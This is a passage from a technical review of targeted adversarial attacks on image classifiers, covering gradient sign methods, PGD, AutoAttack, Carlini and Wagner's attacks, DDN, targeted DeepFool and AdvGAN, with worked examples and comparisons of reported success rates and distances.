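The top and bottom rows choose one target per digit. Carlini and Wagner's best and worst cases choose one per image, so they would lie at least as far apart. (The original table contains an error in the row for 5s: it gives an average of 12.0%, but the nine rates in that row average 20.0%. Using the printed average would lower the 26.4% by less than a point.)

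The mix of source digits matters less if the sample is large. The MNIST test set has 1,135 images of a 1 and 892 of a 5, but weighting each digit by its number of images moves the average only from 26.4% to 26.8%. In a sample of 20 or 30 images, a few extra 1s or 2s could shift the result by several points.

Studies agree to some extent on which pairs of original and target class are easy or hard. Wei's attack never turned a 7 into a 6, and Carlini and Wagner, using other attacks and another network, single out the same pair as one that required a visible change. If the easy and hard pairs were the same everywhere, one could correct for them when comparing papers.

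But much of the pattern depends on the network and the attack. Wei and colleagues found that the easiest targets were 2, 3 and 8 after ten passes through the training data, and 2, 4 and 5 after thirty. Halving or doubling the number of feature maps in the first four layers also changed which digits were easiest to attack. An untargeted fast gradient sign attack with a limit of 0.2 turned 69.1% of 0s into 5s, whereas the Jacobian-based attack turned only 14.7% of 0s into 5s when 5 was the target. When the target was 2, it turned 97.0% of 0s into 2s.

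### Covering every pair

Testing every pair of source and target classes avoids guessing which pairs are easy. For their figures, Carlini and Wagner took the first test image of each digit and attacked it toward each of the other nine digits, making 90 attacks per distance measure. That is enough to illustrate the attacks but too few to estimate a success rate.

Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, used a larger version of this design on CIFAR-10. They took ten correctly classified images from each of the ten classes and aimed each image at the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. They repeated these attacks for every algorithm and perturbation limit. Each pair of original and target classes gets the same number of attempts, so no algorithm can look better because it drew easier targets.

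However, the 900 attempts use only 100 different images. If an image is unusually easy to alter, several of its nine attempts will probably succeed, so the overall success rate is less certain than it would be with 900 separate images. The design is also too small to compare individual pairs of original and target classes, because each pair has only ten attempts and a single success changes its rate by ten percentage points.

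Testing every pair isn't practical with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where Ughi and colleagues chose both images and targets at random. Random choice doesn't bias the measured success rate, but it adds noise. If the true rate is 42%, a test on 1,000 images with one random target each will usually give a result within about 3 percentage points of it, and a test on 100 images within about 10. Researchers comparing several attacks can remove part of this noise by using the same images and targets for all of them.

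### The cost of a chosen target in larger images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, whose study of image size came up earlier, give formal definitions of how vulnerable a network is to targeted attacks. For a source class i, a target class j and an L2 limit ε, they define three risks:

- Risk(i→j) is the probability that an image from class i has some image within distance ε that the network labels j.
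- Risk(j) is the average of Risk(i→j) over all source classes other than j.
- The overall targeted risk is the average over all pairs, of which there are m(m − 1) for m classes.

The averages give every class equal weight, so a class with many images doesn't dominate. The definitions concern whether a suitable image exists, but an attack can fail to find one, so its success rate may be lower than the true risk.

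In the experiments, the pool of images for target j contains every test image that neither belongs to class j nor is already classified as j by the network. This excludes attacks that would succeed without changing the image, but a misclassified image stays in the pools for the remaining targets. The untargeted attacks use only correctly classified images.

#### The theorem

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the added difficulty of choosing the target becomes negligible as images grow. An image with n values between 0 and 1 can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional cube, which the network divides into regions, one for each label. They assume that every region fills at least some share V₀ of the cube, however large n becomes. They also assume that the images of each class i are spread out enough that their probability density never exceeds a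 bound Uᵢ.

Take an image from class i, a target j and a mean squared error γ. With probability at least 1 − Uᵢ exp(−πnγ), either the network already labels the image j, or there is an image with that label within a mean squared error of

γ × (1 + 2√(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))²

A similar guarantee holds for untargeted attacks at a mean squared error of γ, so choosing the target multiplies the error in the guarantee by the factor in brackets, which approaches 1 as n grows.

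The proof relies on the fact that, in a high-dimensional cube, almost every point is close to any region that fills half the cube. Points farther than ε from such a region take up at most exp(−πε²) of the volume. With ten classes, a target region typically fills only about a tenth of the cube, so the proof first extends it by a distance of √(ln(1/V₀)/π) to make it large enough. This distance doesn't depend on n, whereas the L2 distance for a given γ is √(nγ), so the extension becomes a smaller share of the total as n grows.

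The theorem is not very informative for images as small as those of CIFAR-10. If ten regions each fill a tenth of the cube, the fixed part, which is the allowance for choosing the target, is √(ln 10/π), or about 0.86. That is more than twice the average distance of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed to reach a random target on CIFAR-10.

Real images also violate the assumption that classes are spread out, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues themselves found when they fitted a box around the images of each class and measured its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the volume was about exp(−0.80n) for an average class, with n = 3,072. At 96 × 96 pixels it was about exp(−2.91n). Volumes this small make Uᵢ very large, and the guaranteed probability falls below zero for changes of the size that attacks make, so the case for the claim rests on experiments.

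#### The measurements

Malekzadeh Goradel's group used three datasets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with AI-generated pictures to be classified by which of ten image generators made them. The group shrank the images to four sizes and trained 16 networks for each dataset and size, most with some defence. They then attacked the most robust network from each set of 16 and recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The table shows the ratio of this error for targeted attacks to that for untargeted attacks.

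| Dataset and target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed, average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest class | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30, average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30, hardest class | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest class | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

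These are ratios of squared distances. In L2 distance, the fall from 3.82 to 2.25 on VegSeed is a fall from about 1.95 to 1.5 times the untargeted distance. The "hardest class" is one class for the whole dataset, so it is a milder test than Carlini and Wagner's worst case, which picks the hardest class for each image. Some targets needed much larger changes than others, but the attack was feasible in practice for every pair of source and target.

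The ratio falls as image size increases on VegSeed and Food-30, apart from small rises at the largest size. On ResynthDB it falls and then rises above its starting point. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations, because the changes at that size are tiny. Another possible cause is that the type of network that was most robust sometimes changed with image size. For ResynthDB it was one design at the two smaller sizes, a second at 256 and a third, with a different defence, at 400. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, because the same design with the same defence was the most robust at every size. Its average ratio falls at every step.

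The study didn't test MNIST or CIFAR-10. The smallest images in its attack experiments have 12,288 values, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 image and almost 16 times as many as an MNIST image. Carlini and Wagner's results allow a rough check, since their best case is in effect an untargeted attack. Dividing their average-case L2 distance by the best-case distance and squaring the ratio gives about 3.8 for CIFAR-10 and 1.7 for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figure is similar to those for 64 × 64 images, but it is probably too high because about a fifth of the images were already misclassified and needed no change in the best case. The MNIST figure is lower than any in the table, even though MNIST images are the smallest. Image size therefore doesn't reliably predict how much more distortion a chosen target requires when the datasets and networks also differ.

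## Attacks that follow the network's gradients

Fixed-limit attacks use the network's gradient to move the image as far towards the target class as the limit ε allows. Minimum-distortion attacks must also balance each change's progress towards the target class against how much further it moves the image from the original.

Both kinds need a loss to reduce, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. For a target class t it is

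loss(x, t) = −log F(x)ₜ

The loss is 0 if the network gives t a probability of 1 and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, and it has no upper limit. Its gradient, ∇loss(x, t), has one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method changes the image once:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss(x, t))

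The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if there is no slope. Each pixel with a nonzero slope therefore moves by ε in the direction that lowers the loss, and the L-infinity distance is ε.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as an untargeted attack, which adds ε · sign(∇loss(x, y)) to the image to raise the loss of the true class y. The targeted version subtracts ε · sign(∇loss(x, t)) to lower the loss of the target class t. Some papers correctly use a plus sign for the targeted version because they take the gradient of log F(x)ₜ, which is the negative of the loss.

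In an invented example, a linear classifier sorts four-pixel images into three classes. It computes each class's logit by multiplying each pixel value by that class's weight for the pixel and adding the results. The image under attack belongs to class 1, and the target is class 2.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
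| Weights of class 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Weights of class 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Weights of class 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient of the loss | 1.25 | −1.39 | 0.56 | −0.83 | – |
| Altered image, ε = 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | – |

The softmax gives probabilities of 0.557, 0.306 and 0.137. The gradient for each pixel is the sum of the classes' weights for that pixel, each multiplied by the class's probability, minus the target class's weight. For pixel 1 this is 0.557 × 2 + 0.306 × 0 + 0.137 × 1 − 0 = 1.25. The gradient's signs are +, −, +, −, so the attack lowers pixels 1 and 3 and raises pixels 2 and 4. The new logits are 1.25, 1.55 and 0, so the classifier outputs class 2.

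Before the step, class 1 led class 2 by 0.6. The weights of the two classes differ by 2, 2, 1 and 1, so a step of size ε reduces the lead by 6ε, and any ε above 0.1 puts class 2 ahead. If the input had 784 pixels and the weights differed by the same average of 1.5, the step would reduce the lead by 1,176ε, and an ε of about 0.0005 would erase the same lead. Goodfellow's group used this argument to explain that tiny changes can fool a network because many small effects add up when the input has many values. They proposed that neural networks behave enough like linear classifiers to have the same weakness.

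In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the single-step gradient attack reached a random target on only 42% of MNIST images. The gradient approximates the network's behavior only near the original image, and one large step can go beyond that region. On MNIST, the step also loses some of its effect because the background pixels are already 0 and can't get darker.

### Many small steps

The iterative version recalculates the gradient after each small step of size α:

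xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇loss(xₖ, t))), starting from x₀ = x

The Clip function returns any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest allowed value. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, gives the rule in full for the 0-to-255 scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, a pixel that starts at v must stay between v − ε and v + ε, and also between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.3, a pixel that starts at 0.1 can therefore take any value from 0 to 0.4. (Carlini and Wagner's printed formula clips the individual step instead of the total change, which would have no effect when α is smaller than ε.)

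On the linear classifier above, the signs of the gradient never change, so fifteen steps of 0.01 lead to the same image as one step of 0.15. On a neural network, the signs can change at every step. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the iterative version always reached the target class. The tests used steps of 1/256, so an attack needs at least 77 steps to change a pixel by the full limit of 0.3 on MNIST, but only about 8 to change it by 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

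Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the iterative version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Their targeted form aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They wanted it for ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of dog to another. They thought untargeted attacks were sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the classes are few and clearly distinct.

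Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of this method. After each step, it projects the image back to the nearest point within the limit. For L-infinity, this is the clipping described above. For L2, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α. If the total change is then longer than ε, the attack shrinks it to length ε. PGD often starts from a random point within the limit instead of the original image. A researcher can then run it several times from different points and count a success if any run works, so the number of restarts affects the success rate.

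Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops improving, so running it longer adds little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, so the user only has to choose the number of steps. It starts with a large step of 2ε and checks progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check improved the objective, or if the best value hasn't improved since then and it had not reduced the step size at that check. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

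### The targeted runs inside AutoAttack

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's standard test for defended networks. It combines four attacks:

- untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD aimed at nine target classes in turn
- FAB-T, a minimum-distortion attack also aimed at nine target classes
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes random squares of the image

AutoAttack's result is still untargeted, because it counts a success if any of its four attacks produces any wrong label within the perturbation limit. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its targeted attacks try all nine wrong classes, which corresponds to the best case for the attacker. Their success rate therefore can't be used as the rate for one target class chosen beforehand.

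The targeted Auto-PGD runs maximise a special loss, the targeted difference of logits ratio:

−(Z_y − Zₜ) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2)

Here Z_y and Zₜ are the logits of the true class and the target class, and Z₍₁₎, Z₍₃₎ and Z₍₄₎ are the largest, third largest and fourth largest logits. If the four largest logits are 8, 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first and the target second, the loss is −3/(8 − 2) = −0.5. The loss becomes positive once the target's logit exceeds the true class's, even if a third class has a higher logit than both. AutoAttack counts that as a success because it accepts any wrong label.

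Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this loss at −0.5 and doesn't change the predicted labels. The same scaling can stop an attack that uses untargeted cross-entropy, because the probability of the true class gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One defended CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 81.3% on clean images. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but the targeted runs reduced it to 41.2%.

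Croce and Hein also compared targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD with the same type of loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack found more adversarial examples on 35 of 36 defended networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. But on MNIST the targeted attack did worse on six of nine networks, better on two and equally well on one. It had a slight advantage in the comparison, with nine runs per image against five, but four extra runs are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points.

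AutoAttack remained in wide use in 2025 and 2026. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard but notes that some single attacks have since outperformed it. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 validation images per network.

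*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most evaluations don't need the full combination. The study added the four attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table shows the share of images for which at least one attack had succeeded after each addition.

| Defended network | Untargeted Auto-PGD | Plus targeted Auto-PGD | Plus FAB-T | Plus Square Attack |
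| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Sparse ResNet-18 | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

The targeted runs added between 1.5 and 3.6 points on the first three networks, which rely on adversarial training. FAB-T and Square Attack added almost nothing on these networks, but on the first one they raised the average number of forward and backward passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. The last network relies on hiding its gradients, and there Square Attack, a black-box attack, added another 11 points. It is therefore safe to drop Square Attack only when the gradients are known to be reliable.

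Some researchers use a shorter version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images, which gave accuracies about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaced the combination with one attack that considers many target classes and got the same estimates of robustness. The choice of software can also matter. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that Auto-PGD does very well in its original code and much worse in another library.

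### The first minimum-distortion attacks

Minimum-distortion attacks have to satisfy C(x′) = t, a condition that is either true or false and so gives no gradient to follow. Szegedy's group replaced it with a loss and minimised

c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, t)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the L2 distance and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the price of distance. If it is too high, the image barely moves and the attack fails. If it is too low, the image changes more than it has to. The attack repeats the minimisation for different values of c and keeps the closest image that reaches the target. It is known as L-BFGS, after the optimisation algorithm it uses.

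Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change as few pixels as possible. For every pair of pixels, it calculates α, how much increasing both pixels changes the target's logit, and β, how much this changes the sum of all the other logits. Among the pairs with a positive α and a negative β, it changes the one with the largest −αβ. It repeats this process until it succeeds or has changed too many pixels.

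An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. The ImageNet photographs in Carlini and Wagner's tests have about 2³⁶ each, so the researchers recorded the attack as failing on every one. They also point out that β treats all the other classes alike. If a change would raise the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects it, even though that class has no chance of being predicted.

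### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of adding a distance and a loss, but put the constant on the loss and measured the loss on the logits. Their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner part measures how far the strongest other class leads the target class. It is positive while the attack is failing, zero at a tie and negative once the target is ahead. With κ (kappa) at 0, f can't fall below 0, so pushing the image further into the target class doesn't lower f, and the optimization can focus on reducing the distance.

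#### The constant c

We can solve this problem by hand for the linear classifier above. The weights of class 2 minus those of class 1 are w = (−2, 2, −1, 1), whose squared length is 10. As long as class 1 is ahead, the best change for a given c is (c/2) · w, which reduces class 1's lead to 0.6 − 5c. With c = 0.05, the lead is still 0.35, so the attack fails. With c = 0.12, the lead is exactly zero, and the change is (−0.12, 0.12, −0.06, 0.06).

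This change has an L2 distance of 0.19. The fast gradient sign method must change every pixel by 0.1 to reach the same tie, which is an L2 distance of 0.20. The sign method has the smaller L-infinity distance, 0.10 against 0.12, so each attack is better by the measure it was designed for.

Any c above 0.12 gives the same answer here, but on a neural network the answer depends on c. With a large c, the first steps take the quickest route to the target class regardless of distance, and the search may end at an image farther away than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. They recommend the smallest c that works and find it by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. For 70% of images, this gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find with any c,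 and for 98% it was within 30%.

The best constant c varies greatly from image to image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) found best values on MNIST from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). The attack therefore has to search for c, which makes it slow. The usual setting tries nine values per image, with up to 10,000 steps for each value.

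#### Keeping pixel values valid

The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can confuse optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the loss creates flat areas: once a pixel has gone far beyond 1, a small change to it has no effect, so its gradient is zero and the pixel can get stuck there. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

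x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and searched over wᵢ, which can be any number. (These wᵢ are unrelated to the weights in the example.) The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is always valid. A wᵢ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02.

This well-known change of variables performed about as well as clipping after each step in Carlini and Wagner's own comparison on MNIST. For random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping after each step. Clipping inside the loss was clearly worse, at 4.11.

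#### The confidence parameter

With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. A larger κ makes it continue until the target's logit is higher than every other by at least κ, so the target is at least exp(κ) times as probable as any other class. For ten classes, a κ of about 5.2 guarantees the target a probability of at least 95%. A larger κ also requires a larger change to the image.

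Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results and higher values to fool a second network not used in the attack. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of altered images that also fooled the other network rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100%.

### Why cross-entropy did worse

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the loss on 1,000 images. The table gives the MNIST results for four of these versions with the tanh method. The distances are for successful attacks only.

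| Loss to minimise | Success, average case | Mean distance | Success, worst case | Mean distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead of the strongest rival, in logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Lead of the strongest rival, in probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |

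The distances are probably squared, because the square roots of 3.47 and 6.03 (1.86 and 2.46) are close to the L2 distances of 1.76 and 2.60 that the finished attack achieved on the same type of network. If so, cross-entropy needed changes about 12% larger than the logit loss did in the average case. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses, but it never failed, unlike the two based directly on probabilities.

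They explain that no single c works for the whole search. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely changes with any pixel, so c must be very large for the search to alter the image at all. Near the boundary, the probability is far more sensitive to the pixels, and the same c overwhelms the distance term. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger. Logits don't have this problem because the target's logit rises almost linearly between the two images.

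This explanation fits the losses based on probabilities, but it fits cross-entropy less well because cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the probability. While the network is sure of the source class, the gradient of the targeted loss is roughly the gradient of the source logit minus that of the target logit, so it isn't tiny. A better reason may be that cross-entropy has no upper limit and can therefore outweigh the distance, as Rony and colleagues argue. Cross-entropy also keeps falling as confidence in the target class grows, even after that class has won, whereas the logit loss stops at zero.

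One of the seven losses is misprinted as −log(2F(x)ₜ − 2), which is undefined for every probability, and this makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the intended loss was −log(2F(x)ₜ), it is cross-entropy minus a constant, yet it did almost as well as the logit loss, with a mean distance of 3.58.

The choice of loss matters most against defences that enlarge the logits. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and then removes the division, which makes the logits about 100 times larger. The computer then rounds most probabilities, and the gradients calculated from them, to zero. L-BFGS fails on such a network with cross-entropy but works with the logit loss. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack still reached every target, and its average distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

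### The L0 and L-infinity versions, and the distances

The L0 distance has no useful gradient, because a pixel has either changed or not, so Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to reaching the target, restore the least useful pixel to its original value and freeze it. They stop when the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. JSMA instead starts with the original image and changes more pixels as it goes.

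The L-infinity distance depends only on the pixel that has changed most. Penalising it directly makes the search alternate between pixels, shrinking the change to one while the change to another grows. The L-infinity attack instead penalises every pixel that has changed by more than a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues.

All three attacks succeeded on each of the first 1,000 test images in both datasets. The table compares their average distances with those of two earlier attacks.

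| Attack | MNIST, average case | MNIST, worst case | CIFAR-10, average case | CIFAR-10, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Iterative gradient sign (L-infinity) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 | 16 | 33 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA on logits (L0) | 56 | 180 (98% success) | 58 | 150 |

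For a random target, the L0 attack changed about 2% of the pixels in an MNIST image and 1.3% in a CIFAR-10 image. JSMA changed 3.5 times as many on MNIST and about 4.5 times as many on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity attack was only slightly better than the much simpler iterative method. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the L-infinity attack was worse (0.0092 against 0.0078), although the paper's abstract says that the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones.

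The common limits are generous compared with these distances. Madry and colleagues allow an L-infinity change of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, and both are larger than the average distance to even the hardest target. A fixed-limit attack that reaches nearly every target at those limits on an undefended network has therefore not achieved much.

### Similar distances in fewer steps

Later researchers tried to avoid the search over c. The attack by Rony and colleagues, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), treats the direction of the change and its length separately. It begins with a length of 1 and repeats the following steps:

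1. Calculate the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to a fixed length and take a step that makes the target class more likely.
2. If the current image already reaches the target, reduce the allowed length by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the total change to exactly that length, then clip the pixels to the valid range.

The image thus moves back and forth across the boundary of the target class, while step 1 gradually turns it towards the nearest part of that boundary. The attack returns the closest successful image it found.

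Rony's group targeted all nine wrong classes for each of 1,000 images per dataset, using the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner. The worst-case results cover the hardest target for each image, although the group labels them "Least Likely". The table shows success rates, with mean L2 distances in brackets.

| Attack and number of steps | MNIST, average case | MNIST, worst case | CIFAR-10, average case | CIFAR-10, worst case |
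| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner's, 9 × 10,000 | 100% (1.95) | 100% (2.54) | 100% (0.280) | 100% (0.391) |
| Carlini and Wagner's, 4 × 25 | 96.1% (2.83) | 69.9% (5.01) | 99.8% (0.325) | 98.7% (0.506) |
| Carlini and Wagner's, 1 × 100 | 86.9% (2.09) | 31.7% (2.61) | 99.3% (0.310) | 95.8% (0.416) |
| DDN, 100 | 100% (1.98) | 100% (2.60) | 100% (0.293) | 100% (0.417) |
| DDN, 1,000 | 100% (1.95) | 100% (2.53) | 100% (0.287) | 100% (0.405) |

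With 100 steps, DDN came within 3% of the full Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST and within 7% on CIFAR-10. In untargeted tests on the same networks, DDN took 1.5 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images, compared with 857 seconds for Carlini and Wagner, and 4.7 seconds to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1,793. DDN uses cross-entropy, so this loss isn't necessarily a handicap if the attack controls the distance in some other way.

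An attack's name alone does not determine its results. In the table, the Carlini and Wagner attack has a worst-case success rate of 100% or 31.7% on the same MNIST network, depending on how many steps it takes. With the full number of steps, it needed an average L2 change of 1.95 on MNIST and 0.28 on CIFAR-10 here, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 in the original paper. The papers used the same network designs but different trained weights, and Rony's CIFAR-10 network was more accurate, at 85.5% against 80%. Small differences in distance between papers are therefore weak evidence of which attack is better.

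Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, present MarginAttack, which alternates between taking the shortest route to the decision boundary, treating the network as linear, and moving along the boundary towards the original image. They give a formula for targeted attacks but report results only for untargeted ones.

The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-32 from TensorFlow. With an L2 limit of 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, MarginAttack succeeded on 93.3% of images and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 92.1%. The L-infinity version of MarginAttack succeeded on 87.3% when no value could change by more than 1 out of 255. A separate timing test ran both L2 attacks for about a tenth as long. A batch of 200 images took 51 seconds with MarginAttack and 350 seconds with Carlini and Wagner's attack using ten values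 of c.

#### Targeted DeepFool

MarginAttack's first move comes from DeepFool, an older untargeted attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. DeepFool treats the network as linear, calculates the smallest L2 change that would reach the nearest other class, makes that change and repeats until the label changes. Gajjar and colleagues adapted it to a chosen target in 2022. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, simplified the targeted version and added a minimum confidence. Each step adds

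r = (|g| / ‖w‖²) · w

where g is the target's score minus the source class's score and w is the gradient of that difference. On the linear classifier above, g is −0.6 and ‖w‖² is 10, so the first step is 0.06 · w. This is the same change that Carlini and Wagner's method gives, found without any search. It produces an exact tie, so the attack overshoots slightly to cross the boundary.

Labib's group chose random targets and required the network to give the target a probability of at least 95%. The attack succeeded on 95% of images for a LeNet-5 on MNIST, taking 8 steps on average, and on all images for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, taking 14 on average. They report a 94% success rate on CIFAR-10 networks trained with defensive distillation, compared with 77% for Gajjar's version. Carlini and Wagner's attack already had an adjustable confidence, set by κ, although Labib's group presents this as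 a new feature.

Labib and colleagues' distances are hard to compare with those of other attacks because they are reported as a percentage of "the maximum L2 distance". The average for LeNet-5 was 1.29%. If the maximum is the distance between an all-black and an all-white MNIST image, which is 28, the average L2 distance was only 0.36. That is about a fifth of what Carlini and Wagner needed for a random target without any confidence requirement, so Labib and colleagues probably used a different maximum or pixel scale.

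## Trained generators and image deformations

Gradient attacks start over on every image, and some take thousands of steps each time. A generator is a neural network that is trained once on many images to produce the changes, and can then alter any new image in a single pass. The 2018 attack AdvGAN is the usual point of comparison for generators, and ResNet-32 was one of the two CIFAR-10 networks it was tested on. In the same year, much the same team attacked ResNet-32 with stAdv, which bends the image instead of adding a change to each pixel value. Several later papers also attacked ResNet-32 and compared their success rates with AdvGAN's, sometimes incorrectly.

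### AdvGAN

AdvGAN is based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator G takes an image x and outputs G(x), the change to each pixel value, so the altered image is x + G(x). The discriminator D takes altered and unaltered images and estimates the probability that each is unaltered. The classifier under attack is a third network, whose weights stay fixed.

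Xiao and colleagues train the generator to minimise a loss with three parts:

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

- L_adv moves the classifier's answer towards the target class. It is the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, with κ = 0.
- L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), averaged over the images, makes the altered images look real. If D gives an altered image a 10% chance of being unaltered, the second term is log 0.9, or −0.11. At 90% it is log 0.1, or −2.30. The generator therefore lowers its loss by producing images that D mistakes for real ones, while D trains in the opposite direction.
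- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c) penalises a change only if its L2 length exceeds a chosen bound c.

The constants α and β weight each part. The experiments used a least-squares version of L_GAN instead of the logarithmic one because it makes training more stable.

The classifier affects the generator's training only through L_adv. The attacker needs the classifier's weights during training, to calculate how changes to the generator would affect the logits, but needs only the generator's weights to carry out the attack afterwards. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox".

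All the changes had to stay within an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The hinge loss can't guarantee this, since it concerns the L2 length and only discourages large changes. The paper doesn't explain how it enforced the limit, but clipping the generator's output would do it. Xiao and colleagues report these success rates for undefended networks:

| Network | Dataset | AdvGAN's success rate |
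| --- | --- | --- |
| A | MNIST | 97.9% |
| B | MNIST | 97.1% |
| C (Carlini and Wagner's design) | MNIST | 98.3% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% |
| Wide ResNet (w32-10) | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% |

The paper doesn't state which target classes these rates cover. Each generator targets one class, so a rate may be for a single target or an average over several generators.

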